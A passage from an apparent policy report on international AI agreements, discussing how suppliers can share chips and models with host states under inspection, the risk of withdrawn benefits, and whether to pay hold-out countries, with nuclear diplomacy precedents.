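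Sharing can also intensify a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which a lagging country decides to compete once help has brought it close enough to the leader. Giving a country its own large computing cluster might have this effect, but helping it use AI in hospitals is unlikely to.

### Benefits that a supplier can withdraw

North Korea never got the reactors it was promised, and Ukraine's security assurances did not stop Russia from invading in 2014 and 2022. Iran lost its promised sanctions relief in 2018. A small host state that is offered access to chips and models therefore has good reason to ask how long the offer will last.

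In the earlier example, the small host gained $2.5 billion a year at a cost of $1.3 billion. If it thought there was a 50 percent chance of losing the chips and models while the inspections continued, its expected gains would fall to $1.75 billion, still enough to accept. If it also thought there was a 50 percent chance of facing the tariffs anyway, they would fall to $1.35 billion, and a slightly higher secrecy cost would make it refuse. Dennis and colleagues add that a host that planned around the benefits could end up more dependent and more vulnerable than if it had never received them.

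The supplier worries about the reverse problem. If it hands over a model's parameters and the host then expels the inspectors, nobody can retrieve every copy. Access over the internet is safer for the supplier, which can switch it off in minutes, but the host can depend less on a benefit that the other side can easily revoke.

Chips inside the host's territory are a reasonable compromise. The supplier can't easily take them back, so the host can rely on them for several years, and they lose value as better ones appear. Until then, the host could use them to train forbidden models, so the supplier would want inspectors to watch them. Alternatively, the supplier could deliver benefits in stages, sending each shipment after a completed inspection, much as Russia earned money for each shipment of uranium. An independent body could hold payments in advance to protect the host from a change of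 government in the paying country.

A state that gained overwhelming power through AI could break its promises under any of these arrangements without fearing the consequences. If rivals expected one country to gain such power, they might reject even generous terms.

### Paying hold-outs

Ukraine got better terms by bargaining for two years. North Korea obtained aid more than once for much the same concession. It accepted aid for a freeze at Yongbyon in 1994 and for shutting down and disabling the site in 2007. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, complained in 2009 about buying the same concession twice. In 2012 North Korea agreed to another pause in return for 240,000 tonnes of food aid, but the deal collapsed within weeks, before the food arrived.

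Getmansky's results suggest that organisations can reward difficult governments as a normal part of their work. Paying reluctant governments may be an efficient use of a limited budget, but if governments expect these payments, more of them will find reasons to be reluctant.

An AI agreement could discourage countries from holding out for better terms by publishing one set of terms and giving early members the best ones, such as first access to new chips. Trade limits on non-members also help, because a country then loses trade every year it waits. Neither measure would work well on a country the agreement can't do without. The United States or China could hold out for almost any terms, because an agreement that lacked either one would leave much of the world's computing unmonitored. Malaysia, by contrast, would gain little by holding out if Indonesia and Thailand had already signed, since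 customers could move there.
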